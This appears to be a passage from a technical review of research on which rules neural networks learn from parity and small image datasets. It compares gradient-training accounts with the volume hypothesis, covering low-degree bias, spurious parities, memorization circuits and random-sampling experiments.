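This experiment is cleaner evidence about the training path than the chain-of-thought results, because the student's architecture, inputs and final labels are the same with and without the intermediate teacher. Only the labels in the first million steps differ, and the two unsuccessful versions show that changing them is not enough unless they correlate with the right bits. The intermediate teacher shortens only the student's training, since the large teacher had already trained for 10 million steps to find the relevant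 bits. Panigrahi and colleagues also saw faster learning in transformers trained on parities, on artificial grammars and on text from Wikipedia and books. On the grammars and the text, the intermediate teachers relied on shorter stretches of context than the final ones.

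## Data that several rules fit: which rule training learns

Suppose the label is $x_1x_2$, and $x_1$ is +1 in every training example. The rule $x_2$ then fits the data equally well, and more examples of the same kind cannot separate the two. The rules disagree whenever $x_1 = -1$, which is half of all inputs. A network can therefore reach zero training loss even though the data do not determine its behaviour on that half. The main difficulty with a parity on uniform inputs was finding the rule at all, but here training easily finds a rule that fits, and what matters is which rule it learns.

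### A preference for low-degree rules

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, 2023) compare the rules that fit such data by degree, which is the number of bits in a parity. They expand each rule into parities and add the squared coefficients separately for each degree. Of two rules, the lower one has the smaller sum at the highest degree where the sums differ. Exactly one fitting rule is lower than all the others. In the example it is $x_2$, because any weight on $x_1x_2$ adds to the sum for degree 2.

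Their example with a majority vote is less obvious. Three people vote +1 or −1, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The majority is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$. Since $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ is zero on all training inputs, adding any multiple of it doesn't change the fit. Adding $\tfrac12x_3(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ cancels the three-bit term and gives the lowest-degree rule,

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3).$$

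If the votes are −1, −1 and +1, the majority is −1, but this rule outputs +1.

Abbe and colleagues prove that a random features model learns the lowest-degree rule that fits the data. The model is a network with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The result holds for targets that depend on a fixed number of bits, in the limit of infinite width and large $n$. For suitable activation functions, a random hidden unit has a squared Fourier coefficient of order $n^{-j}$ on a parity of $j$ bits, so expressing that parity takes output weights with a squared norm of order $n^j$. Gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero, converges to the fitting solution with the smallest norm.

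If $x_1x_2$ in the opening example has coefficient $a$ and $x_2$ has coefficient $1-a$, the squared norm is $a^2n^2+(1-a)^2n$, ignoring constants. This is smallest at $a = 1/(n+1)$, which is about 0.06 for $n = 15$ and 0.01 for $n = 100$.

The volume hypothesis predicts the same rule here. If we draw output weights from a Gaussian distribution and keep only those that fit the data, their average is exactly the smallest-norm solution.

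Abbe and colleagues have a second set of proofs, for linear networks, in which the path of training explains which rule is learned. If $x_1$ never varies, it acts as a constant, so a linear network can fit a constant in the target with either its final bias or the weights on $x_1$. In a diagonal linear network, each bit's coefficient is a product of two or more weights. When all of these start close to zero, the gradient for each weight contains the other small weights as factors, whereas the gradient for the bias does not. The bias therefore fits the constant before the weights on $x_1$ have moved much. The learned coefficient on $x_1$ goes to zero as the starting weights get smaller. They prove a similar theorem for fully connected linear networks with two layers and offer a conjecture, with supporting experiments, for deeper ones.

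Volume explains only part of this result. Suppose the coefficient on $x_1$ is a product of two weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the bias can always make up the difference. Then half of the solutions that fit the data have a coefficient below about 0.19 in absolute value. Gradient descent can make the coefficient far smaller, depending on where training starts.

### Transformers and the exceptions

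To test nonlinear networks, Abbe and colleagues trained on every allowed input of 15 bits and repeated each run ten times:

| Target | Inputs missing from training | Lowest-degree rule |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2-1.25x_2x_3+1.5x_1x_3$ | $x_1x_2x_3=-1$ | $x_3-1.25x_1+1.5x_2$ |
| $x_1x_2$ | $x_1=x_2=-1$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ |
| Sum of all products of three neighbouring bits on a circle | $x_1=x_2=x_3=-1$ | Same sum, with $x_1x_2x_3$ replaced by terms of degree 2 or less |

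A random features model learned rules very close to those in the right-hand column, and so did a transformer in which every position can attend to every other. The target in the bottom row stays the same when the bits rotate around the circle, but the networks learned a lower-degree rule without this symmetry.

The volume of parameter space that each rule occupies plausibly predicts these results as well. *Neural Redshift* found that many networks compute simple functions even with random weights, and low-degree functions are simple in this sense. But Abbe and colleagues did not measure this volume.

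Other networks followed the preference less strictly. A multilayer perceptron (MLP, an ordinary fully connected network) and a two-layer network that averages its hidden units both kept part of the higher-degree term. Large learning rates could increase that part. The learning rate does not affect which weights fit the data, so solution volume cannot explain this increase.

The preference also weakened when almost all bits were relevant. When the target was a four-bit parity with one bit fixed at +1 and there were no irrelevant bits, the transformer nearly recovered the true four-bit rule. Adding a few irrelevant bits made it learn the three-bit rule instead.

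Transformers with causal attention, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, behaved differently depending on where the relevant bits were. With 16 bits, the target $x_1x_2$ and no separate information about position, fixing $x_1$ left a coefficient of 0.55 on $x_1x_2$, while fixing $x_2$ left −0.02. When the network also received each bit's position, the coefficient after fixing $x_1$ dropped to 0.17. A volume explanation could allow for this, because causal attention makes the architecture asymmetric.

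The same preference helps explain why networks trained on short problems fail on longer ones. For example, if the training inputs for the parity of three bits contain at most one −1, the rule $x_1+x_2+x_3-2$ fits all four of them, but it gives −3 instead of +1 when two bits are −1. For a parity of $k$ bits and training inputs with at most $q$ bits equal to −1, the lowest-degree rule has a mean squared error above $\binom{k-1}{q}^2$. In an experiment with 15 bits, the smaller $q$ was, the less weight an MLP put on the full parity and the more it put on low-degree terms.

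A curriculum can make use of this. Abbe and colleagues first trained an MLP on inputs with few bits equal to −1, then raised the limit on the number of such bits in stages. The lowest-degree rule at each stage contains smaller parities that help the MLP learn the next stage's rule, as in a staircase function. The MLP learned the parity of 30 bits this way, but failed without the curriculum even with 100,000 examples.

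### A simpler rule that is usually right

More often, a simple rule fits most examples in a data set and a harder rule fits all of them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built such data from Boolean functions. In one version, the label is the parity of $k$ "core" bits. The parity of $s$ other bits, with $s < k$, which they call the spurious feature, agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

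The spurious parity has a larger Fourier gap, so a network normally learns it first. For a ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1, the gradient of a spurious bit differs from that of an irrelevant bit by $\lambda-\tfrac12$ times the difference between majority's coefficients on $s-1$ and $s+1$ bits. For a core bit, the gradient differs by ½ times the difference between the coefficients on $k-1$ and $k+1$ bits. With $n = 21$, $s = 4$, $k = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the gradient differs by about 0.0044 in magnitude for a spurious bit and 0.00027 for a core bit, so the spurious signal is about 16 times stronger.

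Once it has done so, the core parity's gradient shrinks. Under the cross-entropy loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. A network that uses the spurious parity as well as possible assigns probability $\lambda$ to the label this parity predicts. The error is therefore $1-\lambda$ on the fraction $\lambda$ of examples where the two parities agree, and $\lambda$ on the remaining $1-\lambda$. The average is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with ½ for an untrained network, so the core gradient shrinks by a factor of

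$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

This factor is 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.6$, 0.64 at 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with networks of 100 hidden units and fresh examples. The time to learn the core parity hardly changed until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, and then rose steeply. The formula fits this pattern better than the initial gradients do, because with the sizes above, the spurious signal is already stronger than the core signal at $\lambda = 0.53$. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the networks eventually learned the core parity completely. A spurious parity slowed them down even when it was almost as complex as the core one.

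Most hidden units specialized in either the spurious bits or the core bits. When $\lambda$ was high, the spurious group of units remained after the network had learned the core rule, because keeping a positive coefficient on the spurious parity still lowered the loss. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the coefficient that minimizes the loss is 2.2 before the network learns the core rule, and it drops only to about 1.1 however large the core coefficient becomes. At $\lambda$ around 0.6, the spurious group faded. Retraining only the output layer on balanced data improved the networks by reducing the weights on the spurious group.

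The order was less clear with staircase functions rounded to ±1. A network learned parts of a 7-step spurious staircase and a 14-step core staircase at the same time. Several methods for removing spurious features stop training early and treat the examples the network gets wrong as exceptions to the spurious rule. These methods worked on the parities but not on the staircases, because the network had already learned some of the core rule by the time training stopped.

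With unlimited data, the volume hypothesis predicts the same final rule, since only the core rule is always right, but it doesn't predict the delay. On a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many parity runs ended with little of the core rule, and the outcome depended heavily on the starting weights. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the spurious parity would leave about 2,000 exceptions to memorize. If those networks fit their training data, they are evidence against the volume hypothesis, because a rule with 2,000 separate exceptions should occupy much less of the parameter space than one ten-bit parity.

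### Dense and sparse subnetworks

Memorization can be one of the competing rules. Barak and colleagues observed delayed generalization, in which a network first fit its sample without learning the parity and found the parity later. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined the hidden units during this change. They trained networks of 1,000 ReLU units on 1,000 examples of a parity with $n = 40$ and $k = 3$, using weight decay and five random seeds.

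To find the units that mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. While the network was memorizing, its predictions depended on a large share of the units. When test accuracy jumped, the number of units needed to reproduce the predictions fell by orders of magnitude, to 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 in the five runs. Shortly before the jump, the weights of these few units grew rapidly while those of most others decayed.

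Merrill and colleagues point out that eight units can compute the parity by detecting one pattern of the three bits each, and they also found a construction with six. They suspect that the networks used something similar, but the evidence is only that the numbers match. A network with four units also exists. If $X$ is the sum of the three bits and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, the parity equals

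$$1+2\sigma(X-1)-\sigma(X+1)-\sigma(-X-1),$$

where the constant counts as one of the units. Training never found this version.

The volume hypothesis predicts the parity as the final rule, because memorizing 1,000 labels constrains the weights much more than one three-bit parity does. The memorizing phase has to be explained by training speed. Training doesn't find the four-unit network, even though that network leaves more units free. This is uncertain evidence against the hypothesis, because there are far more ways to choose eight units out of 1,000 than four, and a unit that detects one pattern may work with a wider range of weights. Weight decay also pulls the unused weights towards zero instead of leaving them free to vary.

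### The low-hanging fruit prior

In the experiments so far, networks usually learned whatever reduced the loss soonest. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post, generalizes this. It accepts that simple solutions occupy large regions of the parameter space, but argues that SGD searches greedily. Because each step follows the current gradient, training adds one useful circuit (a part of the network that does one subtask) after another. The result should be a collection of shallow circuits, even if there is a simpler solution that training can't find piece by piece.

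As an example of the disagreement with volume, suppose the parameters are binary and the search guesses them at random. Two circuits need 10 correct parameters each, and each reduces the loss by itself, so the search can keep whichever it finds first. Another circuit solves the whole task with 15 parameters but does not reduce the loss until all 15 are correct.

| | Two circuits of 10 parameters | One circuit of 15 parameters |
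|---|---|---|
| Expected guesses | $2^{10}+2^{10}=2{,}048$ | $2^{15}=32{,}768$ |
| Share of parameter space | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-15}$ |

The single circuit is 32 times more common by volume, so a random draw from all solutions would select it 97 percent of the time. But a search that tries both routes side by side, making one guess for each at every step, completes the two small circuits first about 94 percent of the time.

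The two accounts sometimes agree. If the single circuit needed only 8 parameters, it would be both more common and quicker to find. With two circuits of 10 parameters each, the accounts disagree only when the single circuit needs between 12 and 19. An experiment can therefore distinguish the accounts only if the simplest rule is also hard to find in steps.

The post's own experiment doesn't meet this condition. It combined images of handwritten digits with ten kinds of pattern so that the digit and the pattern always had the same label. A network could classify the images by either one, and the two tasks were similarly complex. The network learned both tasks at similar rates, in separate circuits.

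The loss rose when the researchers moved the weights in a direction that preserved one circuit but disabled the other, which they had not expected. They explain this with an example in which each circuit gives the correct label probability 1 for 90 percent of images and gives ten labels equal probability for the rest. One circuit alone then has an average cross-entropy loss of $0.1\ln 10\approx0.23$. If the two circuits fail independently, both fail on only 1 percent of images, and the loss with both is 0.023. After learning one circuit, training can therefore still reduce the loss by learning the other. But a network with both circuits also fits better than a network with one, so the volume hypothesis may predict both circuits too.

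The post also reports that on modular addition, several circuits often formed at almost the same time. This complicates its account, because a purely greedy search would find them independently.

### Noisy parities in MLPs and transformers

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) runs a closer test on data in which every rule is a parity of known size and reliability. Each parity has its own block of input bits and uses a random half of them. A parity's size is the number of bits in its block, and its reliability is the fraction of examples in which it agrees with the label. Paren compared a three-layer MLP with a small transformer. Runs usually lasted 10,000 steps with batches of 256, and stopped early if training accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

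With one fully reliable parity and 8,000 examples, both networks learned parities up to size 16 and classified new inputs perfectly. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, so the networks had seen at most an eighth of them. Many other functions fit the same examples, and the volume hypothesis also predicts that networks learn the parity rather than memorize the examples. With ten times as many examples, the MLP learned parities up to size 22.

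Both networks had more difficulty learning less reliable parities. The MLP often memorized the noisy examples, while the transformer was less sensitive to noise and more sensitive to size. Paren attributes this difference to transformers' stronger bias toward simple functions. But the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and used weight decay and dropout, which both discourage memorization. The MLP used neither, and these differences could also explain the results. The volume hypothesis explains little about these noisy runs because the parity does not fit every training label.

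*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also found that transformers can learn sparse parities from noisy inputs. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one element at a time, failed even with modest noise. But transformers usually failed on random functions of $k$ bits. With noisy inputs, the best predictor can be a simpler rule than the true one. Suppose a function of three bits is −1 on one pattern and +1 on the other seven, and noise flips each bit with probability ¼. When the noisy input shows the exceptional pattern, the true input matches it with probability only $0.75^3\approx0.42$, so always answering +1 gives the fewest errors. For a three-bit parity with the same noise, the true rule is still the best predictor, although it is right only 56 percent of the time.

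Peters and colleagues describe this difference in terms of sensitivity, which is how often flipping one bit changes the output. For random functions, the best rule for noisy data usually has lower sensitivity than the true function. Transformers already tend to learn low-sensitivity functions, and the researchers used this tendency to trap them in a wrong solution. Somewhat surprisingly, an extra penalty on high sensitivity let the transformers escape. A volume account would also predict the simpler rule, so these failures don't distinguish it from a path account.

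### When more varied data slows training

The transformer sometimes did worse with more training examples. The table shows its accuracy on a fully reliable parity of size 18. In the right-hand column, the number of steps was 1.25 times the number of training examples, so each example appeared about 320 times regardless of data set size.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | 1.25 steps per example: training / test |
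|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| 240,000 | not run | 100% / 100% |
| Fresh examples only | 50% / 50% | not run |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the smallest set and couldn't fit the largest ones. Given more steps, it learned the parity from 80,000 examples, so it had failed because it learned too slowly. In another comparison, test accuracy fell when Paren doubled the network's width and the number of steps and used 240,000 examples instead of 8,000. Training on a tenth of the data for the first 90 percent of the steps helped.

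Paren argues that more varied data slows the transformer even when the number of repetitions stays the same. At size 22, training accuracy was 90 percent with 24,000 examples and 77 percent with 240,000. But test accuracy was higher with the larger set, at 70 percent compared with 60, so the smaller set's advantage in training accuracy may reflect easier memorization. The results also vary between runs. With 8,000 examples, both columns of the table are for 10,000 steps, but their test accuracies differ by 5 points.

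The results at size 12 suggest, more specifically, that accidental correlations in the smaller samples helped the transformer learn. It reached 100 percent test accuracy with 24,000 examples, 97.5 percent with 80,000 and 50 percent with fresh ones. Neither the variety of inputs nor a lack of repetition explains these differences, because only 4,096 inputs of this size exist. A set of 24,000 examples contains nearly all of them, and fresh sampling repeats each one about 625 times in 10,000 steps. However, a fixed sample contains some inputs more often than others, which creates small correlations between parts of the parity and the label that weaken as the sample grows. Paren did not measure gradients or Fourier gaps to test this explanation, but cites work by Liu and colleagues (2026) that attributes faster training on small data sets to such sampling biases.

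Solution volume can't explain the size-12 results. The weights that fit the data are practically the same in all three cases, because the data determine the label of almost every input.

### Five weak parities against one strong one

With two parities in the data, both networks learned to use the more reliable one whenever they had at least 80,000 examples. A harder data set had five parities, with sizes from 4 to 12 and reliabilities from 60 to 100 percent. Paren arranged the errors so that the weaker parities could not correct each other, and only the largest parity was right on every example. No network came close to perfect test accuracy. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer did best, at almost 78 percent, just under the 80 percent that the parity of size 8 gives alone. With more data, the MLPs did better.

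The most informative comparison with volume used five weak parities, each correct on 60 percent of examples, and one strong parity that was always correct. A majority vote of the weak parities is correct on about 68 percent of examples. The weak parities had size 2, 4 or 6, and the strong one had a size between 2 and 14. Training lasted up to 100,000 steps.

With 8,000 examples, both networks fit about 99.9 percent of the training data. Yet when the weak parities had size 4 or 6, both networks had trouble using the strong parity once its size reached 10. When the weak parities had size 2, making each a single bit, the networks failed only when the strong parity had size 14.

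Paren concludes that the networks had too little data to learn the strong parity. But 8,000 examples are far more than enough to identify it, since there are only 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 bits. The same number of examples was also enough to learn a parity of size 16 when nothing else in the data predicted the label. The weak parities therefore seem to have led training to a different solution that combines them with memorized examples.

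This resembles the illustration with binary parameters, because each weak parity reduces the loss by itself, while finding part of the strong parity does not. But a vote of the weak parities leaves about 2,500 of the 8,000 examples to memorize, and the strong parity leaves none. A volume account that equates simple rules with large regions should therefore favor the strong parity by a wide margin, but the networks did not learn it.

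Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. Paren did not measure how much of the parameter space either solution occupies. Training also stopped as soon as a network had fit almost all its examples, so the networks had no time to switch to the strong parity later, a change that would resemble the delayed generalization in the networks of Merrill and colleagues.

Fresh examples make memorization impossible. The MLP then learned larger strong parities than before, but the transformer often did worse than with 8,000 examples.

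## Gradient training compared with sampling solutions by volume

Few of the parity experiments measured how much of the parameter space each solution occupies. Researchers have estimated these volumes mainly for small image sets, where they can compare a typical solution with the one that training finds. The volume hypothesis was originally worded cautiously. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* quotes it as proposing that the bias of neural networks "may arise from the volume disparity of different basins".

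A stronger version predicts that a network picked at random, under a fixed distribution over weights, from all those that fit the training data will usually generalize as well as one trained by gradient descent on the same data. Gradient descent would then only make the search faster, and the architecture and the data would determine what kind of solution it finds.

### Why more data improves a random solution

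A network that errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Suppose that one random network in a million has an error of 2 percent, and all the others are right half the time. Averaged over training sets, these shares of the parameter space fit the data:

| Training examples | Good networks that fit | Bad networks that fit | Good share of those that fit |
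|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $8.2\times10^{-7}$ | $9.8\times10^{-4}$ | 0.08% |
| 20 | $6.7\times10^{-7}$ | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ | 41% |
| 30 | $5.5\times10^{-7}$ | $9.3\times10^{-10}$ | 99.8% |

The good region shrinks slightly with more examples, but the bad region shrinks much faster. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* describes this effect for minima of the loss. Models trained on all of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, are also minima of the loss on 1 percent of it. Training on that 1 percent never reaches them, which the paper attributes to the much larger volume of worse minima.

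With enough data, random sampling learns any rule that occupies some volume in parameter space, so an informative test has to compare it with gradient descent on the same number of examples.

### Guess and Check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared gradient training with Guess and Check, a method that repeatedly draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network classifies all the training images correctly. They used LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights, and trained it on 2 to 32 images to distinguish two classes from MNIST or from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Larger training sets would require too many draws. If random networks labelled each image by a coin flip, fitting 32 images would take about 4.3 billion draws, and every further image would double that number.

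LeNet can fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so some solutions that fit the training data generalize very badly. Guess and Check nevertheless generalized about as well as SGD, and much better than linear models.

This result depends on how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks. They rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size, computed the training loss, and compared only networks with similar losses. In their slides, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most Guess and Check networks have higher losses. They also tested other gradient-free methods on larger samples, including Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time. These methods also generalized about as well as SGD, but they search locally instead of sampling by volume, and the researchers note that these tests do not directly support the hypothesis.

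### The effect of the starting weights

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of the similarity to the starting weights. In the networks they studied, scaling a layer's weights by a positive number scales the outputs by the same number, so the predicted class doesn't change. Guess and Check therefore gives the same results whether the weights range from −1 to 1 or from −0.2 to 0.2.

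SGD does depend on this scale. Under the cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is the correct class's lead. This factor is 0.27 for a lead of 1 and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for a lead of 20. Starting weights between −1 and 1 give large outputs, so SGD almost stops once it has classified every training image correctly, even if the boundary between the classes still passes close to some of them.

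Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks per method, all of which fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The network and the training images are the same in all three rows, so the volume of solutions cannot explain the jump to 96.3 percent. The researchers also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already had zero training error. Further training improved almost all of them and gave them accuracies and losses like those of ordinary SGD, so training moved away from typical solutions even when it began at one.

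Peleg and Hein found that SGD was more accurate than Guess and Check at the same loss. They stopped SGD after one epoch, when its losses overlapped with those from Guess and Check. This tested whether SGD does better only because it reaches lower losses, as Chiang and colleagues' grouping suggests and a defender of the volume hypothesis could argue.

They also questioned how Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss. The original method divides the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, but only the largest singular value limits how far the layer can stretch an input. For example, a layer whose 100 singular values are all 1 doesn't stretch any input, but its Frobenius norm is 10. With three such layers, the method needlessly divides the output by 1,000.

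Wide layers can have more singular values, so this normalization distorts comparisons between widths. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest output slope they found at any training or test image. At a fixed loss, wider networks found by Guess and Check looked better under the old normalization and worse under the new one.

Averaging accuracy over all networks that fit the data avoids this problem. In three architectures, with up to 32 images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10, increasing width improved SGD's accuracy but hardly changed that of Guess and Check. The probability that a random network fit the data also stayed about the same. Increasing depth made Guess and Check less accurate, and SGD's accuracy either fell too or did not improve. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small samples.

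### Estimating volume with a random walk

Measuring volumes for larger training sets requires a method that doesn't rely on randomly drawn weights happening to fit the data. Physicists developed the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate a system's density of states, the number of states at a given energy. For neural networks, the corresponding quantity is $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

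Pakman and colleagues applied the algorithm to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. A network with $N$ such weights has exactly $2^N$ settings, so volume is simply a count. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of $g$ for every pair of accuracies and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, and otherwise undo it.
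3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current pair by a factor $f$ greater than 1.

If one pair of accuracies has four times as many networks as another, random flips reach it more often, but the acceptance rule corrects for this. With correct estimates, the walk visits all pairs equally often. While an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. Once the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces $f$ with its square root and restarts the count, which makes later corrections smaller. Pakman and colleagues started with $\log f = 1$ and stopped at $\log f = 2^{-17}$, after 17 reductions.

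This gives the relative size of each group of networks, including groups that random guessing would never find. To save time, the researchers covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy in a 10-point range around the most common value. They divided this range among four or six walks, which exchanged networks where their ranges overlapped. The longest run still took 645 hours, or almost 27 days.

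### Typical networks that beat SGD

Before this work, *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had used versions of the algorithm for networks with continuous weights. The paper treats the logarithm of volume as an entropy, as in physics. At each level of training loss, it compares the test performance of the highest-entropy networks, or a volume-weighted average, with the mean of many SGD runs.

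One simple task was to classify 40 points on two spirals. The typical networks were clearly more accurate than networks trained with SGD in all eight experiments. They also did better at predicting house prices and at classifying digits and photographs. On a chemistry task with a pretrained language model, where only the final layers could change, they were slightly better than the SGD-trained networks or about equal to them.

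The advantage of random solutions over trained networks shrank as the networks became wider. In a regression task with 250 training points, it disappeared at width 1,000, where the network had over a million weights. For this task, the random solutions were compared with networks trained by Adam, because SGD performed much worse. So a random solution can match a well-trained network, but the evidence that it does better comes mainly from narrow networks.

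These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the number of training examples explained the difference, and tested training sets of intermediate size.

### Binary networks with 30, 300 and 600 examples

The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with all ten classes equally represented. The base network had 75,958 binary weights. A deeper version had one more convolutional layer, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. The gradient-trained networks used Adam and BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each binary weight so that small steps can accumulate.

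On MNIST with 30 examples, the typical base network that fit the data was right on 28.5 percent of test images, compared with 58.7 percent after full-batch gradient descent. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The table shows how many points the typical fitting network was behind, with 30, 300 and 600 examples in that order:

| Images and network | Behind full-batch gradient descent | Behind SGD |
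|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Every gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30. Between 300 and 600 examples, however, the gap behind full-batch gradient descent grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper MNIST network. The gaps with SGD also grew slightly for this network and for the base and deeper Fashion-MNIST networks. These increases could be due to chance, because results varied by several points between training runs.

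Full-batch gradient descent, which has no mini-batch noise, was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so mini-batch noise does not explain the advantage of gradient training here.

The test accuracies also became more concentrated as the data grew, so a random network that fit the data was more likely to have close to the typical accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that optimization matters most when data are scarce and the volume of solutions has more influence as data increase.

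The shrinking gap is weaker support for the volume hypothesis than it looks, because any two methods that both approach 100 percent accuracy must converge. With 30 examples, the base network's typical solution on MNIST made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio rose between 30 and 600 examples for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In all six rows of the table, full-batch gradient descent with 300 examples was more accurate than the typical solution with 600.

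Networks with the same test accuracy can compute different functions. For example, two networks can both classify 75 percent of images correctly but make different mistakes. A full test of the hypothesis would therefore measure the volume of each function, but the experiment measures only the volume of each accuracy level.

### What else differs between the experiments

The number of examples alone does not reconcile the two sets of results. The spiral task had only 40 training points, and the digit task of Yang and colleagues had 250 images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues found large gaps. The number of weights per example also varied widely:

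| Experiment | Weights | Training examples | Weights per example | Typical solution compared with gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, digits | 362 | 250 | 1.4 | Better |
| Yang and colleagues, smallest spiral network | 116 | 40 | 2.9 | Better |
| Yang and colleagues, house prices | 6,661 | 730 | 9 | Better |
| Yang and colleagues, chemistry | 38,501 | 449 | 86 | Slightly better or equal |
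| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST, base | 75,958 | 600 | 127 | 13.5 points worse |
| Yang and colleagues, width 1,000 | Over 1 million | 250 | Over 4,000 | About equal |

Typical solutions did best where the network had few spare weights. But the bottom row is an exception, and the networks in Pakman and colleagues' work had binary weights, so the ratio cannot be the whole explanation.

The two groups also defined a solution differently. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, included every network that classified all the training examples correctly, however narrowly. Yang and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss. Their digit results reach an average loss of about 0.018, at which a network typically gives the right label a probability of 98 percent, so networks that barely fit the data are excluded. Chiang and colleagues had also found that Guess and Check generalizes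 better at lower losses, so the different definitions could explain part of the disagreement. Applying both definitions to the same networks would show how much.

### Theory for random solutions

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies the question in matrix factorization, where the learner sees part of a table of numbers and must fill in the rest using a product of weight matrices. The paper proves that Guess and Check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number grows.

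A table with two rows and two columns shows why width can hurt. Suppose that each entry is the product of one number assigned to its row and another assigned to its column. If the top row is 2 and 4 and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6, because the second row is 1.5 times the first. A product of two matrices of width 1 always has this form, so any weights that fit the three known entries give 6.

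With width $r$, each entry is a sum of $r$ such products. For independent random weights and large $r$, the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices makes one direction grow much faster than the rest, so each entry of the product is again close to a row number times a column number.

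These effects of width and depth differ from those in image networks, where Peleg and Hein found that width didn't affect the performance of Guess and Check and depth made it worse. Pakman and colleagues found that typical wide networks were usually somewhat better than narrow ones, and that depth had mixed effects. Whether a larger network favors good solutions evidently depends on which functions the extra weights make common.

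Madhow and Wang's theorem gives a guarantee for ReLU networks. Its bound holds for every small network that fits into the large one and explains the data, so the smallest such network gives the tightest bound.

They also allow wrong labels, even though the random network must fit those too. In the notation used earlier, suppose an adversary changes $c$ of the $m$ labels by a bounded amount. The error is then at most of order

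$$\frac{r\,(r_0\,\ell + c)\,\ell_0}{m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. To prove this, they add a component to the small network that produces a narrow spike at every wrong label. This larger network fits the whole sample but differs from the true function only near the spikes. The bound is still weak for wide networks. Even without the logarithms, 1 percent wrong labels and a width of 100 make it at least 1, which says nothing.

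### What volume predicts for a parity

With unlimited data, every network with zero loss computes the parity, so the relative volumes of different functions don't matter. With very few examples, wrong functions probably fill most of the region of parameter space that fits the data, so both accounts predict failure.

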